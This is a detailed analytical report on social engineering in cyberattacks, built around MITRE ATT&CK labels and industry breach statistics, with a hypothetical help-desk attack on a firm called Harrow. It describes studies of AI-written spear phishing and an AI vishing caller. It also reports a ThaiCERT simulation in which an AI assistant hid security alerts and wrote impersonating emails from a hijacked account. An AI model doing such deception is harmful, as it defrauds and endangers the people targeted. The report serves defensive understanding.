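Email spoofing is the technique here that depends least on manipulating people. The attacker alters hidden fields in an email so that it seems to come from somebody else. Companies can guard against this with automatic checks of whether the sending server is authorised and whether the message carries a valid digital signature. MITRE describes attackers exploiting companies that run these checks but set their mail systems to take no action when a message fails. Forging the sender is a technical step, and a person is manipulated only when a recipient believes the forgery. The forgery can also fool a mail filter rather than a person,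 so a count of everything under T1684 may include forged emails that nobody read.

In the same release, MITRE added techniques for preparing a deception. *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre affiliated with MITRE, includes two technical steps, one for creating false documents, personas, voices and videos, and another for using public AI services to research targets.

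### Detecting an odd message followed by an odd approval

If an attacker gets an employee to do something the employee is allowed to do, the action alone gives a security system little evidence of an attack. The message alone may not help either, since companies receive urgent requests all day. To detect social engineering, MITRE advises looking for a suspicious message or request followed soon afterwards by a sensitive action, such as a password reset, a change of role, a financial approval or a change in who can see a file.

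MITRE suggests watching particularly for requests from people the employee doesn't usually deal with, new devices, and approvals outside working hours. At Harrow, the call came from a number the help desk had never seen. A reset followed within minutes, and then somebody logged in to the clerk's account from an unfamiliar computer. Any one of these might happen on an ordinary payday, but the combination would have justified ringing the clerk back before allowing the login.

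The message to the sales manager would be harder to catch because it came from the finance director's real account, and finance directors normally write to sales managers. A system that tracked how rarely anybody exported every contract at once might still have flagged the export. MITRE's *Internal Spearphishing* (2019) recommends starting detection earlier in the attack, with an unusual login to the account that sends the message. It also warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop this technique, because it abuses ordinary system features.

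The approach depends on the company having a record of the message. For phone calls, MITRE suggests checking call logs for numbers already known to be malicious, which would not catch an attacker who used a new number or faked a familiar one. A bribed employee may have made the arrangement in person, leaving no record. If an attacker spends two months befriending a target, a rule that checks only the previous hour will pick up the action but not the suspicious contact that led to it. MITRE publishes no figures with these rules on how many attacks they catch or how many innocent approvals they flag, so a company would have to measure this itself.

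Calling the employee back before resetting a password needs no detection rule, and it works even if nobody notices anything strange about the first call.

### One help desk call, several labels

If an analyst at Harrow codes only the phone call, not the research before it or the login after it, at least four ATT&CK labels fit. The caller pretends to be the payroll clerk, and the help desk worker resets the clerk's password and reads out the new one.

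| Label | Tactic | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gather Victim Identity Information: Credentials (T1589.001) | Reconnaissance | The caller obtains the clerk's password |
| Phishing for Information: Spearphishing Voice (T1598.004) | Reconnaissance | The caller uses a phone conversation to get it |
| Phishing: Spearphishing Voice (T1566.004) | Initial access | An employee gives a stranger the means to enter a system |
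| Social Engineering: Impersonation (T1684.001) | Stealth | The caller pretends to be somebody the help desk trusts |

None of these labels is wrong. The initial access label is the most debatable, because MITRE distinguishes phishing from phishing for information by whether malicious code runs, and none ran during the call. But MITRE also defines the voice form of phishing as "manipulating a user into providing access to systems", which is what happened.

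MITRE's own coding is similar. Its record of LAPSUS$ mentions the group's calls to help desks three times: as gathering credentials, as voice phishing for information, and as impersonation. All three entries cite the same March 2022 Microsoft report, which described a single behaviour, so a reader who counted the entries would count that behaviour three times.

The labels also give different impressions of how far the attack has got. "Reconnaissance" suggests the attacker is still outside, but by the end of the call Harrow's attacker has a working password and is a few seconds from using it. A busy security team might treat reconnaissance alerts as low priority and leave this one until the next morning.

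### Why counts of social engineering differ

Multiple labels cause problems when somebody adds them up, but they do little harm when an analyst is describing one attack, because each label covers a different aspect of it.

Other classification systems divide these techniques differently. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, distinguishes phishing from pretexting, which means acting out an invented scenario. Phishing "always involves getting data from the victim", according to *T1598.004 Spearphishing Voice Mappings*, in which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense relates VERIS to ATT&CK. Pretexting does not transfer data, according to the Center's mapping for internal spearphishing, as with a fraudulent payment.

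Under those rules, the call to Harrow was phishing, because the help desk worker read out a password. If the worker had instead registered the attacker's phone as the clerk's, so that the attacker could approve logins, the call would have been pretexting, because no data would have left the company. The lie, the employee and the lesson for Harrow would all have been the same. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense relates both phishing and pretexting to ATT&CK's phishing for information, so translating between the two systems doesn't show which label applies.

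A deception can also be filed outside the social category. Getting people to paste a malicious command into their own computer works only if they believe a fake error message, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1204.004 Malicious Copy and Paste* relates it to a malware category in VERIS.

These choices can change the answer to a simple question. Imagine that a company has four incidents in a year:

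- A caller tricks the help desk into resetting a password.
- An employee pastes a malicious command from a fake error page.
- A contractor takes a bribe to install remote management software.
- The company pays criminals not to publish its stolen files.

All four cases contain a human step, because the attacker had to deceive, bribe or coerce somebody. But an analyst who counts incidents labelled Social Engineering in ATT&CK might find only one, the help desk call. The pasted command would be a second if the analyst decided that pasting it counted as following the attacker's instructions, which MITRE's definition allows. The analyst would probably file the contractor under user execution and the ransom under financial theft. Counting labels instead of incidents could give a total of four for the help desk call alone.

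T1684 also complicates comparisons over time, because it did not exist before April 2026. Its recorded use would rise from zero as analysts adopted the label, even if attackers' behavior had not changed. For a fair comparison, someone would have to recode the older reports.

So a statement that a certain share of attacks involve social engineering means little without the rule used to count them. The share depends on whether the total includes bribery, ransom payments and pasted commands, and on whether it counts attacks, steps or labels. A company deciding how much to spend on its help desk and how much on software updates would learn more by going through its own incidents and asking whether each attack would have failed if a particular person had said no.

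## Manipulation during reconnaissance and initial access

Before calling the help desk, Harrow's attacker knew the payroll clerk's name and who ran the company's IT support, but could not log in to anything. The help desk worker provided the login. At this point in an attack, a person can supply any of six things, each of which the attacker could also get, at least in part, by technical means.

| What the person supplies | How the attacker asks | What the person does | What the attacker obtains | Technical substitute |
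|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A question from somebody who seems entitled to ask | Answers it | Names, phone numbers, procedures | Searching public web pages |
| A credential | A fake login page, or a call from supposed IT staff | Types in or reads out a password | A working login | Buying the password, guessing it, or stealing it with malware |
| A reset | A call from a supposedly locked-out employee | Resets the password or changes the login settings | Control of the employee's account | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
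| A click | A message with a link or attachment | Opens it | A visit to a fake page, or a chance to run code | Exploiting a flaw in a server that faces the internet |
| A command | A fake error page, or a supposed IT helper | Pastes and runs it | A malicious program running on the employee's computer | Exploiting a flaw that lets code run without anyone's help |
| A job | An application under a false identity | Hires the applicant | An employee's account, equipment and salary | Taking over an existing account, which brings no salary |

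Information is often the easiest of these to get without asking anyone. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about the 7,741 employees of a German university and found some for 4,010. Language models then turned the search results into profiles and tailored emails for about three cents each. But an attacker who wants to know how Harrow's help desk checks a caller's identity will probably still have to ask someone.

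Criminals known as initial access brokers break into companies and sell the access, including credentials, to others. According to the *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. Buying an account is a technical step for the buyer, but the broker may have deceived somebody to get it. Other attackers bribe employees and contractors for their passwords, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

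A password reset is particularly useful against a company that also asks for a second proof of identity, because the attacker can get that changed on the same call. Mandiant describes a group overlapping with Scattered Spider that posed as employees and asked help desks to do both. In another campaign, in the first half of 2025, callers convinced employees to connect an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application to their company's data. Approving the connection gave the attackers access, as a stolen password would have.

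Attackers also pose as the help desk. Verizon describes a common scheme in which they fill an employee's inbox with spam by signing the employee up for many mailing lists. Someone claiming to be from IT then contacts the employee over Microsoft Teams and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares access to their computer. The attacker needs no malicious code to get in and often uses remote access tools the company has approved.

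A click alone may not give an attacker access. If it opens a fake login page, the attacker still needs the employee to enter a password, and if it opens an attachment, the attacker may still need a software flaw. Pasting the attacker's command does more, because the employee then runs the malicious program.

Getting hired gives an attacker legitimate access from the first day. Mandiant traced 6% of its 2025 investigations to insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers. Attackers can also use recruitment to lure people who already work at the target. Verizon describes spies who try to recruit a company's employees to learn about its internal affairs, or who ask them to fix software that contains malware.

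Attackers could also get most of these things by threatening someone. Verizon reports data from one contributor, covering almost 270,000 computers, which suggests that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work computer to view extremist, violent or exploitative material. This gives a rough idea of how many employees attackers could blackmail, but the data contains no evidence that any attacker did so.

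### How often intrusions begin with a person

Verizon and Mandiant both publish yearly figures on how attackers first get in. Their categories are similar enough to compare, though not identical.

| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% ("pretexting") | 11% ("voice phishing") |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
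| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Percentage of what | About 20,000 breaches, leaving out those caused by employees' own errors or misuse | Mandiant's investigations in which it could identify how the attacker got in |

In both datasets, exploited software flaws are the most common way in and account for nearly a third of cases. The two kinds of deception in the table add up to 22% for Verizon and 17% for Mandiant, or 23% for Mandiant if insiders are included. These figures probably underestimate how many intrusions begin with a human step, because several other categories can conceal one. When the first sign of an attack is a login with a valid password, Mandiant usually records the way in as stolen credentials, and Verizon says it often doesn't know where such passwords came from. If Harrow had kept no record of the call to its help desk, an investigator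 would have seen only a valid login.

Mandiant also puts malicious advertisements and fake downloads under "web compromise", which makes up 8% of its cases. Tricking people into pasting in a command falls among its smaller categories. A further 10% of cases began with access that another group had already obtained, by whatever means.

Verizon distinguishes phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits, from pretexting, in which the attacker holds a conversation with the target by phone, text or email. Verizon would therefore count the Harrow call as pretexting, although it is phishing under the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping rules. The distinction helps companies choose defenses. They can teach employees to check an email's sender, but they need firm rules about resets to protect a help desk from a convincing caller.

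The share of breaches that Verizon attributes to credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year. About a third of that fall came from relabelling, because Verizon had begun listing pretexting as a way in and put some breaches there that it would once have counted as credential abuse. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%.

The evidence for a decline in email phishing is stronger. Mandiant's figure fell from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Some of the latest drop may be due to a change in categories, because Mandiant now counts email separately from phone calls and messaging apps.

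### Which breaches the percentages describe

Mandiant's figures cover only organisations that discovered an intrusion and brought Mandiant in. A small firm that loses money to a fake invoice may never hire an investigator. Verizon's data is broader because it comes from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers and police forces, but the contributors change from year to year. For the 2026 edition, Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. A single software flaw can produce hundreds of victims in such a campaign, so the expansion may have contributed to the rise in exploited flaws from 20% to 31%.

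The ranking also depends on what the attackers were after. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common ways in were access obtained by another group (30%), software flaws (27%) and repeated password guessing (20%). Neither voice nor email phishing was large enough to appear as a category. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud systems, according to SecurityWeek, voice phishing came first at 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17% and stolen credentials at 16%. Email phishing accounted for 15% and software flaws for 6%. A company that keeps its customer records in a cloud service should probably worry more about phishing calls to its help desk than Mandiant's overall figure of 11% suggests.

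An IBM study of 602 breached organisations used another set of categories. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that attackers used voice or text-message phishing in 17% of cases and social engineering such as impersonating help desk staff in 13%. A phone call from an attacker pretending to be the help desk seems to fit both categories, so adding the two figures could count some cases twice.

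Verizon's figure that 62% of breaches involved a "human element" is easy to misread, because it covers any unintentional contribution by a person, including mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong customer. The security company DomainTools reproduces a breakdown from the 2025 edition, when the total was 60%. Credential abuse was involved in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and employees' interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to 76% rather than 60% because one breach can involve several of them, as when an attacker phishes for a password and then uses it.

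Of the four components, only social actions measure manipulation directly. Credential abuse may involve no manipulation, for example if a malicious program copied the password from an infected computer. The human element also leaves out some human steps. An employee who takes a bribe to hand over a password would not count, because the act is intentional.

### Trials of AI-written phishing emails

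We can't tell from these statistics how much AI helps an attacker deceive people, because they don't compare AI-written messages with other messages sent to similar people, as a controlled trial can. Czybik and colleagues ran the largest trial of AI-personalised emails as part of the university's regular security training, and measured who clicked on a link.

Their automated system sent personalised emails to 3,310 employees, and 330 (10.0%) clicked. A senior researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Of the 99 people who received one, 24 (24.2%) clicked. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails. The click rate was 4.1% for a human-written message about a password reset and 3.7% for an AI-written survey invitation.

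Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate compared with generic phishing. Personalisation does seem to help, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who was sent a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who were sent a generic one had none. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and how much information there was.

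The personalised emails were least effective against people with the most public information. Only about 6% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of people with a small or medium amount. This may be because they are more used to unexpected invitations from strangers. They were also slightly less likely to click on the generic emails, although that difference was small enough to be chance.

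Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer another possible explanation in *Engineered Persuasion*: extra details give an email more chances to be wrong. They asked 180 working adults in the US to judge emails written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at four levels of personal detail. The lowest level mentioned only the person's workplace, and the highest added their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project. With each step up in detail, the emails' average rating for convincingness rose by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of a participant saying they'd open the link rose by 28%. But about a third of the comments that judged the personal details were negative, usually because something did not fit the participant's real work. Some participants also said that a genuine request would have come through Teams or an internal website.

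The participants in this survey knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they only reported what they would do. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison. The survey is therefore good evidence about what makes a pretext believable, but not about how many people would fall for one. Researchers often accept this limitation for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, compares how suspicious people find AI-written and real phishing emails, because testing personalised attacks on their actual targets could harm them.

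An older trial found much higher click rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The same results had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so they show what AI could do two years ago.

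The two trials reached different results on whether AI matches a skilled human. The older trial had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a large difference between the two. The newer trial also had few human-written personalised emails, but allowing for chance, their click rate was probably between 17% and 34%, well above the AI's 10%. However, Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own computers and made little effort to optimise them, so they describe their result as a conservative lower bound. Neither trial tested the models available in late 2026, which may well have closed the gap.

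### AI phone calls

The evidence on AI phone calls is older and more artificial. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a trial of vishing (voice phishing) in which an AI system called ViKing phoned 240 people who had been given office scenarios to follow. ViKing tried to get them to reveal sensitive information, such as the chief executive's direct number or a secretary's username and password, and succeeded with 124 of them (52%). Participants refused outright in about a quarter of the calls, sometimes citing company policy.

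The trial compared participants given different instructions and did not compare AI callers with human ones. The callers succeeded considerably less often as the instructions about protecting information became more explicit, but some participants still disclosed it. This suggests that a clear rule makes a help desk safer even against a fluent caller. The 52% figure is a poor guide to real offices, because people may be more careless with a password from a scenario than with their own, or more careful because they know they are in a study.

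### Why a click rate is not a breach rate

For an attack to succeed after a click, the employee still has to enter a password or run something, the company's other defences have to let the attacker make use of it, and the attacker has to reach valuable data before anybody intervenes. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data. In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, a click led to a page of advice about phishing, and the researchers did not measure what would have happened next. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), an older study of about 9,000 university employees, also measured what people did after clicking, because the university's system recorded separately whether they opened an email, clicked on the link and entered their login details.

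The conditions of a trial can also raise or lower the click rate. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let all their emails through, which a real attacker could not rely on. But the staff had received a warning and training materials a week before the emails began, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Ordinary company exercises produce much lower rates than any of these trials. In Verizon's data, the median click rate was 1.4% across 8,395 simulated email campaigns. For simulations by phone or text message it was about 2%, but that figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

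A low click rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one person. If each of *n* employees independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Harrow's 400 employees and a click rate of 1.4%, that is more than 99%. If only one click in twenty gives the attacker a working login, the chance of getting at least one is about 24% at the same click rate.

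The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but it represents something a company can change. Requiring a second proof of identity would make many phished passwords useless without changing the click rate. It would help less if Harrow's help desk still registered a new phone for anyone who sounded like the payroll clerk.

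## Manipulation after entry: privileges, lateral movement, exfiltration and extortion

After logging in as the payroll clerk, Harrow's attacker needed only one more person's help, because a sales manager had to approve bulk exports. A ransom demand would also have depended on somebody at Harrow agreeing to pay.

| Stage | What the attacker already holds | What still blocks the way | Whom the attacker manipulates | Technical alternative |
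|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | An ordinary account, or an administrator's password without the second proof of identity | Limits on the account, or a login prompt | Help desk staff or the administrator | Exploiting a flaw or cracking a weak password |
| Lateral movement | An employee's account and mailbox | Other people's logins | Colleagues and business partners | Remote administration tools and stolen passwords |
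| Exfiltration | Access to data, or to someone who controls data or money | Export rules, monitoring, payment approvals | An employee who can send the data or money | Copying files to cloud storage |
| Extortion | Stolen data, or systems the victim can no longer use | The victim's refusal | Whoever decides whether to pay | None for the ransom, though the attacker may sell the data instead |

The evidence for manipulation is strongest for lateral movement and extortion. Investigators regularly find phishing emails sent from hijacked accounts, and extortionists collect a ransom only if someone agrees to pay. For privilege escalation, the published figures combine cases where attackers deceived administrators with cases where they bypassed a login by technical means. For exfiltration, cases of employees sending money to fraudsters are common, but the evidence on recruited insiders comes from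 a handful of cases.

### Getting an administrator's permissions

An ordinary account usually can't create other accounts, switch off security software or open every folder. An attacker who needs to do these things can look for a software flaw, as at Harrow, or take over the account of someone who already has the permissions.

An attacker can take over such an account by calling the help desk, as LAPSUS$ did in a case that MITRE takes from a 2022 report. More recent reports describe similar calls but usually place them at the start of an attack. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report from a company that helps victims of extortion, lists help desk manipulation and password resets under initial access. Initial access and privilege escalation can coincide, since an attacker who gets an administrator's password reset on the first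 call doesn't need to escalate later. This may be why few examples of such resets after entry have been published.

Attackers also deceive administrators directly. *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that "device compromise" rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering malicious devices. Once a company's login system accepts the attacker's device, the attacker may be able to approve later logins without deceiving anyone again. This percentage doesn't show how common these calls are, or how many came after the attacker was already inside.

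If the attacker has an administrator's password but no registered device, repeated login prompts may wear the administrator down into approving one. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* found some form of multi-factor authentication (MFA) abuse in almost a third of the incidents its response team handled that quarter. In Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026*, the category "authentication abuse" reached 65%, up from 35% a quarter earlier. Neither figure measures manipulation alone, because both include technical methods. The 2026 category also covers stolen session tokens (which keep a user logged in) and old login systems that don't require a second proof of identity. Wearing down a user counts as privilege escalation only if the account has more permissions than the attacker already had.

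Number matching makes accidental approval harder. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to enter it on their phone. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request just to stop the notifications. The attacker would have to contact the user and supply the number, which gives the user another chance to become suspicious.

Attackers often need nobody's help at this stage. In April 2026, Talos responded to an attack by users of the Sinobi ransomware, who had installed a disguised remote management tool. They used a software service account with an easily cracked password to move through the network with standard administration tools, and encrypted computers across the company after about three days. Training staff to recognise suspicious calls would not have protected that account, because no employee had to approve its logins.

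Talos also often saw attackers use valid accounts to gain privileges. The label "valid accounts" can hide a deception, just as "stolen credentials" can at entry.

### Why a hijacked account makes a lie more believable

In lateral phishing, which MITRE calls internal spearphishing, the attacker uses one employee's account to send phishing messages to other people. Harrow's attacker did something similar with the finance director's account, but to get an approval rather than another password.

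The message comes from a real address, so it passes checks for forged senders. The recipient may know the sender or report to them. The attacker can also learn from the mailbox who works with whom, what they are discussing and how the owner writes.

An attacker who has hijacked an account can also use it to answer recipients' doubts. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, examined 154 hijacked accounts, 107 of which received at least one reply to a phishing email. In 27 cases the attacker wrote back to reassure somebody, sometimes with a detailed story about the supposed document. In 30 cases the attacker deleted phishing emails or related replies within 30 seconds, so that the account's owner would be less likely to notice them. Employees often learn to check a strange request with the person who sent it, but if they do so by replying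 to the email, their question goes to the attacker.

Attackers can get part of this advantage without hijacking an account. Talos describes attackers making messages appear to come from inside the company by abusing Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature that lets printers and scanners email documents to staff. Unlike a hijacked account, Direct Send doesn't give them an employee's old messages.

### The 2019 study of lateral phishing

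Ho and colleagues, from several universities and the email security company Barracuda, carried out the first large study of lateral phishing. They analysed 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations had sent between April and October 2018. They chose 23 organisations that had already reported lateral phishing, and picked the other 69 at random from Barracuda's customers. They identified attacks from reports by users and administrators, and from a detector they built to look for suspicious links and unusually large sets of recipients, whose findings they checked by hand.

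The 154 hijacked accounts belonged to 33 organisations and had sent 1,902 phishing emails. Ten of the 69 randomly chosen organisations, about 14%, had at least one incident in the seven months.

The researchers couldn't see whether an attack had succeeded, so they inferred it from what happened next. Suppose Alice's hijacked account sends Bob a phishing email, and Bob's account then starts sending phishing emails too. They counted the attack on Bob as a success if the phishing emails from the two accounts were similar, or if Bob had sent a reply suggesting he had fallen for the one he received. The emails from Bob's account also had to either follow within two days of the attack or closely copy it.

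By this test, 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) together led to the capture of at least 23 more. The successful attackers' median rate was one new account for every 542 colleagues they contacted, and the best rate was one for every 26. Across all 154 accounts, the attackers wrote to 41,740 colleagues, or roughly 1,800 for each new account.

The true success rate was probably higher, because the researchers would have missed an attacker who took over Bob's account and quietly read his email, as well as any account captured at another company. The estimate could instead be too high if an attacker already controlled both accounts, but requiring Bob to have received Alice's email made this less likely.

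Most attackers made little use of what they could have learned from the mailbox. Only 7% of the 180 incidents had a topic tailored to the recipient or organisation, and three used the recipient's name. The usual stories were a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. But the detector was more likely to catch attacks on many people at once. It would have missed the message to Harrow's sales manager, which had one recipient and no link, so the study provides little evidence about careful attacks on a single person.

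### Newer evidence on messages from colleagues

Ho and colleagues did not test whether people trust an internal sender more than an outsider. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, came closer by varying the internal sender. This is a later version of the university study that recorded clicks and logins separately. The university's security team sent 9,129 employees one of three kinds of simulated phishing email, all apparently from inside the university:

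- a supervisor asking for information about professional development
- an official address offering glasses for a solar eclipse
- an unfamiliar employee offering remote work

Almost 11% of the people who received the supervisor's email entered data, compared with about 3% for the eclipse email and 1% for the job offer. The supervisor's email therefore worked about ten times as well as the job offer from an unknown colleague, but the difference may not be due to the sender alone, because filling in a form about professional development is also a more ordinary request than taking a surprise job.

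The researchers also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data. The 34 who answered rated how much different factors had influenced their decision to trust the email. On average, they gave the internal address 4.8 out of 5 and urgency 3.4. Some had talked about professional development with their supervisor that day. The respondents may not be typical, but their answers fit the idea that a familiar context matters more than pressure.

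GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the other half. Overall, 5.4% of recipients entered data in response to the AI's emails and 4.8% in response to the professional's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are far higher than one in 542, partly because the trial's emails bypassed the spam filters and the researchers counted everyone who entered data. Ho and colleagues counted only people whose accounts went on to send more phishing.

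The same university had also suffered a real attack of this kind, which affected seven accounts. The attacker targeted senior staff, hoping to divert payments to an overseas account. The response took more than 2,000 hours of staff time, at an estimated cost of $73,500.

Incident responders still see internal spearphishing regularly. In the third quarter of 2025, Talos found phishing from compromised accounts in a third of its cases, up from a quarter. In one, the attacker sent almost 3,000 emails to colleagues and outside partners. About 30 employees received one, and at least three clicked. In an earlier case, reported by the news site DIGIT, an attacker with one stolen email login successfully phished a dozen more employees. By the second quarter of 2026, internal spearphishing was the lateral movement technique Talos saw most often.

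Simple technical limits can reduce the damage. In one of the 2026 cases, the attacker sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam emails from a single mailbox. With a cap on outgoing messages, far fewer people would have received them, though those who did would have been no more suspicious.

Attackers who want control of servers usually move by technical means. Coveware found lateral movement in 76% of its extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026, and describes attackers relying on the remote access tools that administrators use. In a 2025 case described by Talos, attackers moved from a public-facing server to an internal database server through a trusted connection between the two. Coveware's findings probably differ from Talos's because the attackers were after different things. An attacker who wants more mailboxes can ask their owners to log in to a fake page, but there may be nobody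 to ask for access to a database server.

AI may lead attackers to do more with a compromised mailbox. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* describes a simulation in which researchers gave an AI assistant access to a compromised account. The assistant hid security alerts, helped identify the chief executive as the next target and wrote them an email in the account owner's style. The researchers then took over the chief executive's account. The simulation shows that an assistant can do work most of the 2018 attackers didn't bother with, but it doesn't measure how often such emails would fool real executives.

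### Getting data or money out through an employee

An attacker who can open the files they want can often just copy them. Exfiltration and lateral movement each appeared in 76% of Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026. The attackers favoured ordinary cloud storage and file transfer services, whose traffic looks much like the victim company's own. Such a transfer needs a human step only if a person controls the last barrier, as the sales manager did at Harrow.

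A recruited insider can make much of the work in the earlier stages of an attack unnecessary. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how a member of the Medusa ransomware gang offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through the employee's work computer. The gang member planned to compromise the BBC's systems and hold its data for ransom.

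An insider can be involved in an attack without an outsider having manipulated anyone. A disgruntled employee who steals designs on their own initiative is the attacker, and copying the files is a technical step. A North Korean IT worker who gets a job under a false identity deceives the employer during hiring, but may later copy data without further deception. The Medusa offer was different because it depended on an employee accepting a bribe.

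Coveware thinks such offers will become more common. It argues that falling ransom payments are pushing gangs towards large companies that can afford big ransoms. These companies fix known flaws quickly, so deception and bribery may be the only ways in. The reasoning is plausible, but the main new evidence is one attempted bribe.

Gangs would probably also use bribes selectively. Coveware's average ransom payment that quarter was $376,941, and 15% of that is about $57,000. Only 23% of victims paid, so an insider who received nothing if the employer refused could expect about $13,000 on average. That is a poor return for risking a job and a criminal conviction. A gang would also be giving up far more than the typical price of an ordinary account, which was about $700 in Verizon's figures. It would presumably demand a much larger ransom from an organisation as large as the BBC.

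Cases of employees being deceived into sending money are much better documented. Ho and colleagues cite an FBI estimate that business email compromise caused $12.5 billion in losses in 78,617 reported incidents between October 2013 and May 2018, an average of about $159,000 each. To take the money by technical means, an attacker would have to control the payment system and get past its approvals. An employee who believes a false payment request can make both steps unnecessary.

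Attackers can obtain data in a similar way, though there is less published evidence of this. In 2026, the Silent Ransom group targeted law firms by phoning staff and posing as IT support. Coveware reports that some of the group's members also walked into law offices, persuaded employees to let them use a computer for supposed maintenance, and took files from the machines. In those cases, the attackers gained entry and exfiltrated data in a single visit, with no need for lateral movement.

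Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 leading US law firms. Coveware describes the open letter containing this forecast as a message of fear, uncertainty and doubt, so the forecast is better evidence of the company's alarm than of how many victims there will be.

### The decision to pay

After completing every technical step, an extortionist still has to get somebody to pay. Some attackers encrypt the victim's systems and offer to sell the key, others threaten to publish stolen data, and many do both. Katos and colleagues describe how ransomware attackers coerce victims, using countdown clocks to create urgency and chat channels to negotiate.

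CL0P, a criminal gang, often runs campaigns in which payment is the only step that needs anyone at the victim organisation to act. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) explains that the gang buys an unknown flaw in a widely used business product, uses it to copy data from as many organisations as possible, and then demands money from each. It doesn't encrypt anything, and often doesn't enter the victim's own network. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021.

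CL0P's latest campaign seems to have been less successful. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the gang had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and that the security company GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. GuidePoint attributes this to most of the stolen files being engineering documents, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal data. But gangs often remove paying victims from their public lists, so the victims still named are disproportionately those who refused.

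Extortion can also involve deception, because the attacker may promise to delete stolen data and then keep it. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data from victims who had paid. Silent Ransom's chat logs leaked in 2026 and identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. A company can test a decryption key it has bought, but it can't verify that every copy of its data is gone.

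### How many victims pay

Several organisations publish ransom payment rates, but they count different groups of victims. *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos, covers victims whose data the attackers had encrypted. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) gives broader figures from Verizon and from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

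| Source | Period | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | July to September 2025 | All its extortion cases | 23% |
| Coveware | July to September 2025 | Data theft only | 19% |
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | Data theft only | 15% |
| Coveware | July to September 2026 | Data theft only | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint, reported by Hinton | July to September 2026 | 29 negotiation clients | Just under 21% |
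| Chainalysis, reported by Trent | 2025 | Ransomware victims | About 28% |
| Verizon, reported by Trent | 2026 report | Ransomware victims | 31% |
| Sophos | 2026 survey | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |

The Sophos figure is higher in large part because it covers only victims whose data was encrypted. Sophos found that 56% of attacks succeeded in encrypting data, and that 48% of those victims paid. If nobody else paid, about 27% of all the attacks would have ended in payment, close to the Chainalysis figure. Victims also have a stronger reason to pay when they can't use their systems than when the attacker offers only to keep stolen data private.

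Payment rates have fallen over the longer term, but the quarterly changes are less reliable. The share of GuidePoint's clients that paid dropped from 50% to just under 21% in a year, or from nine clients out of 18 to about six out of 29. Coveware regards the small increase in its own rate in the third quarter of 2026 as normal variation.

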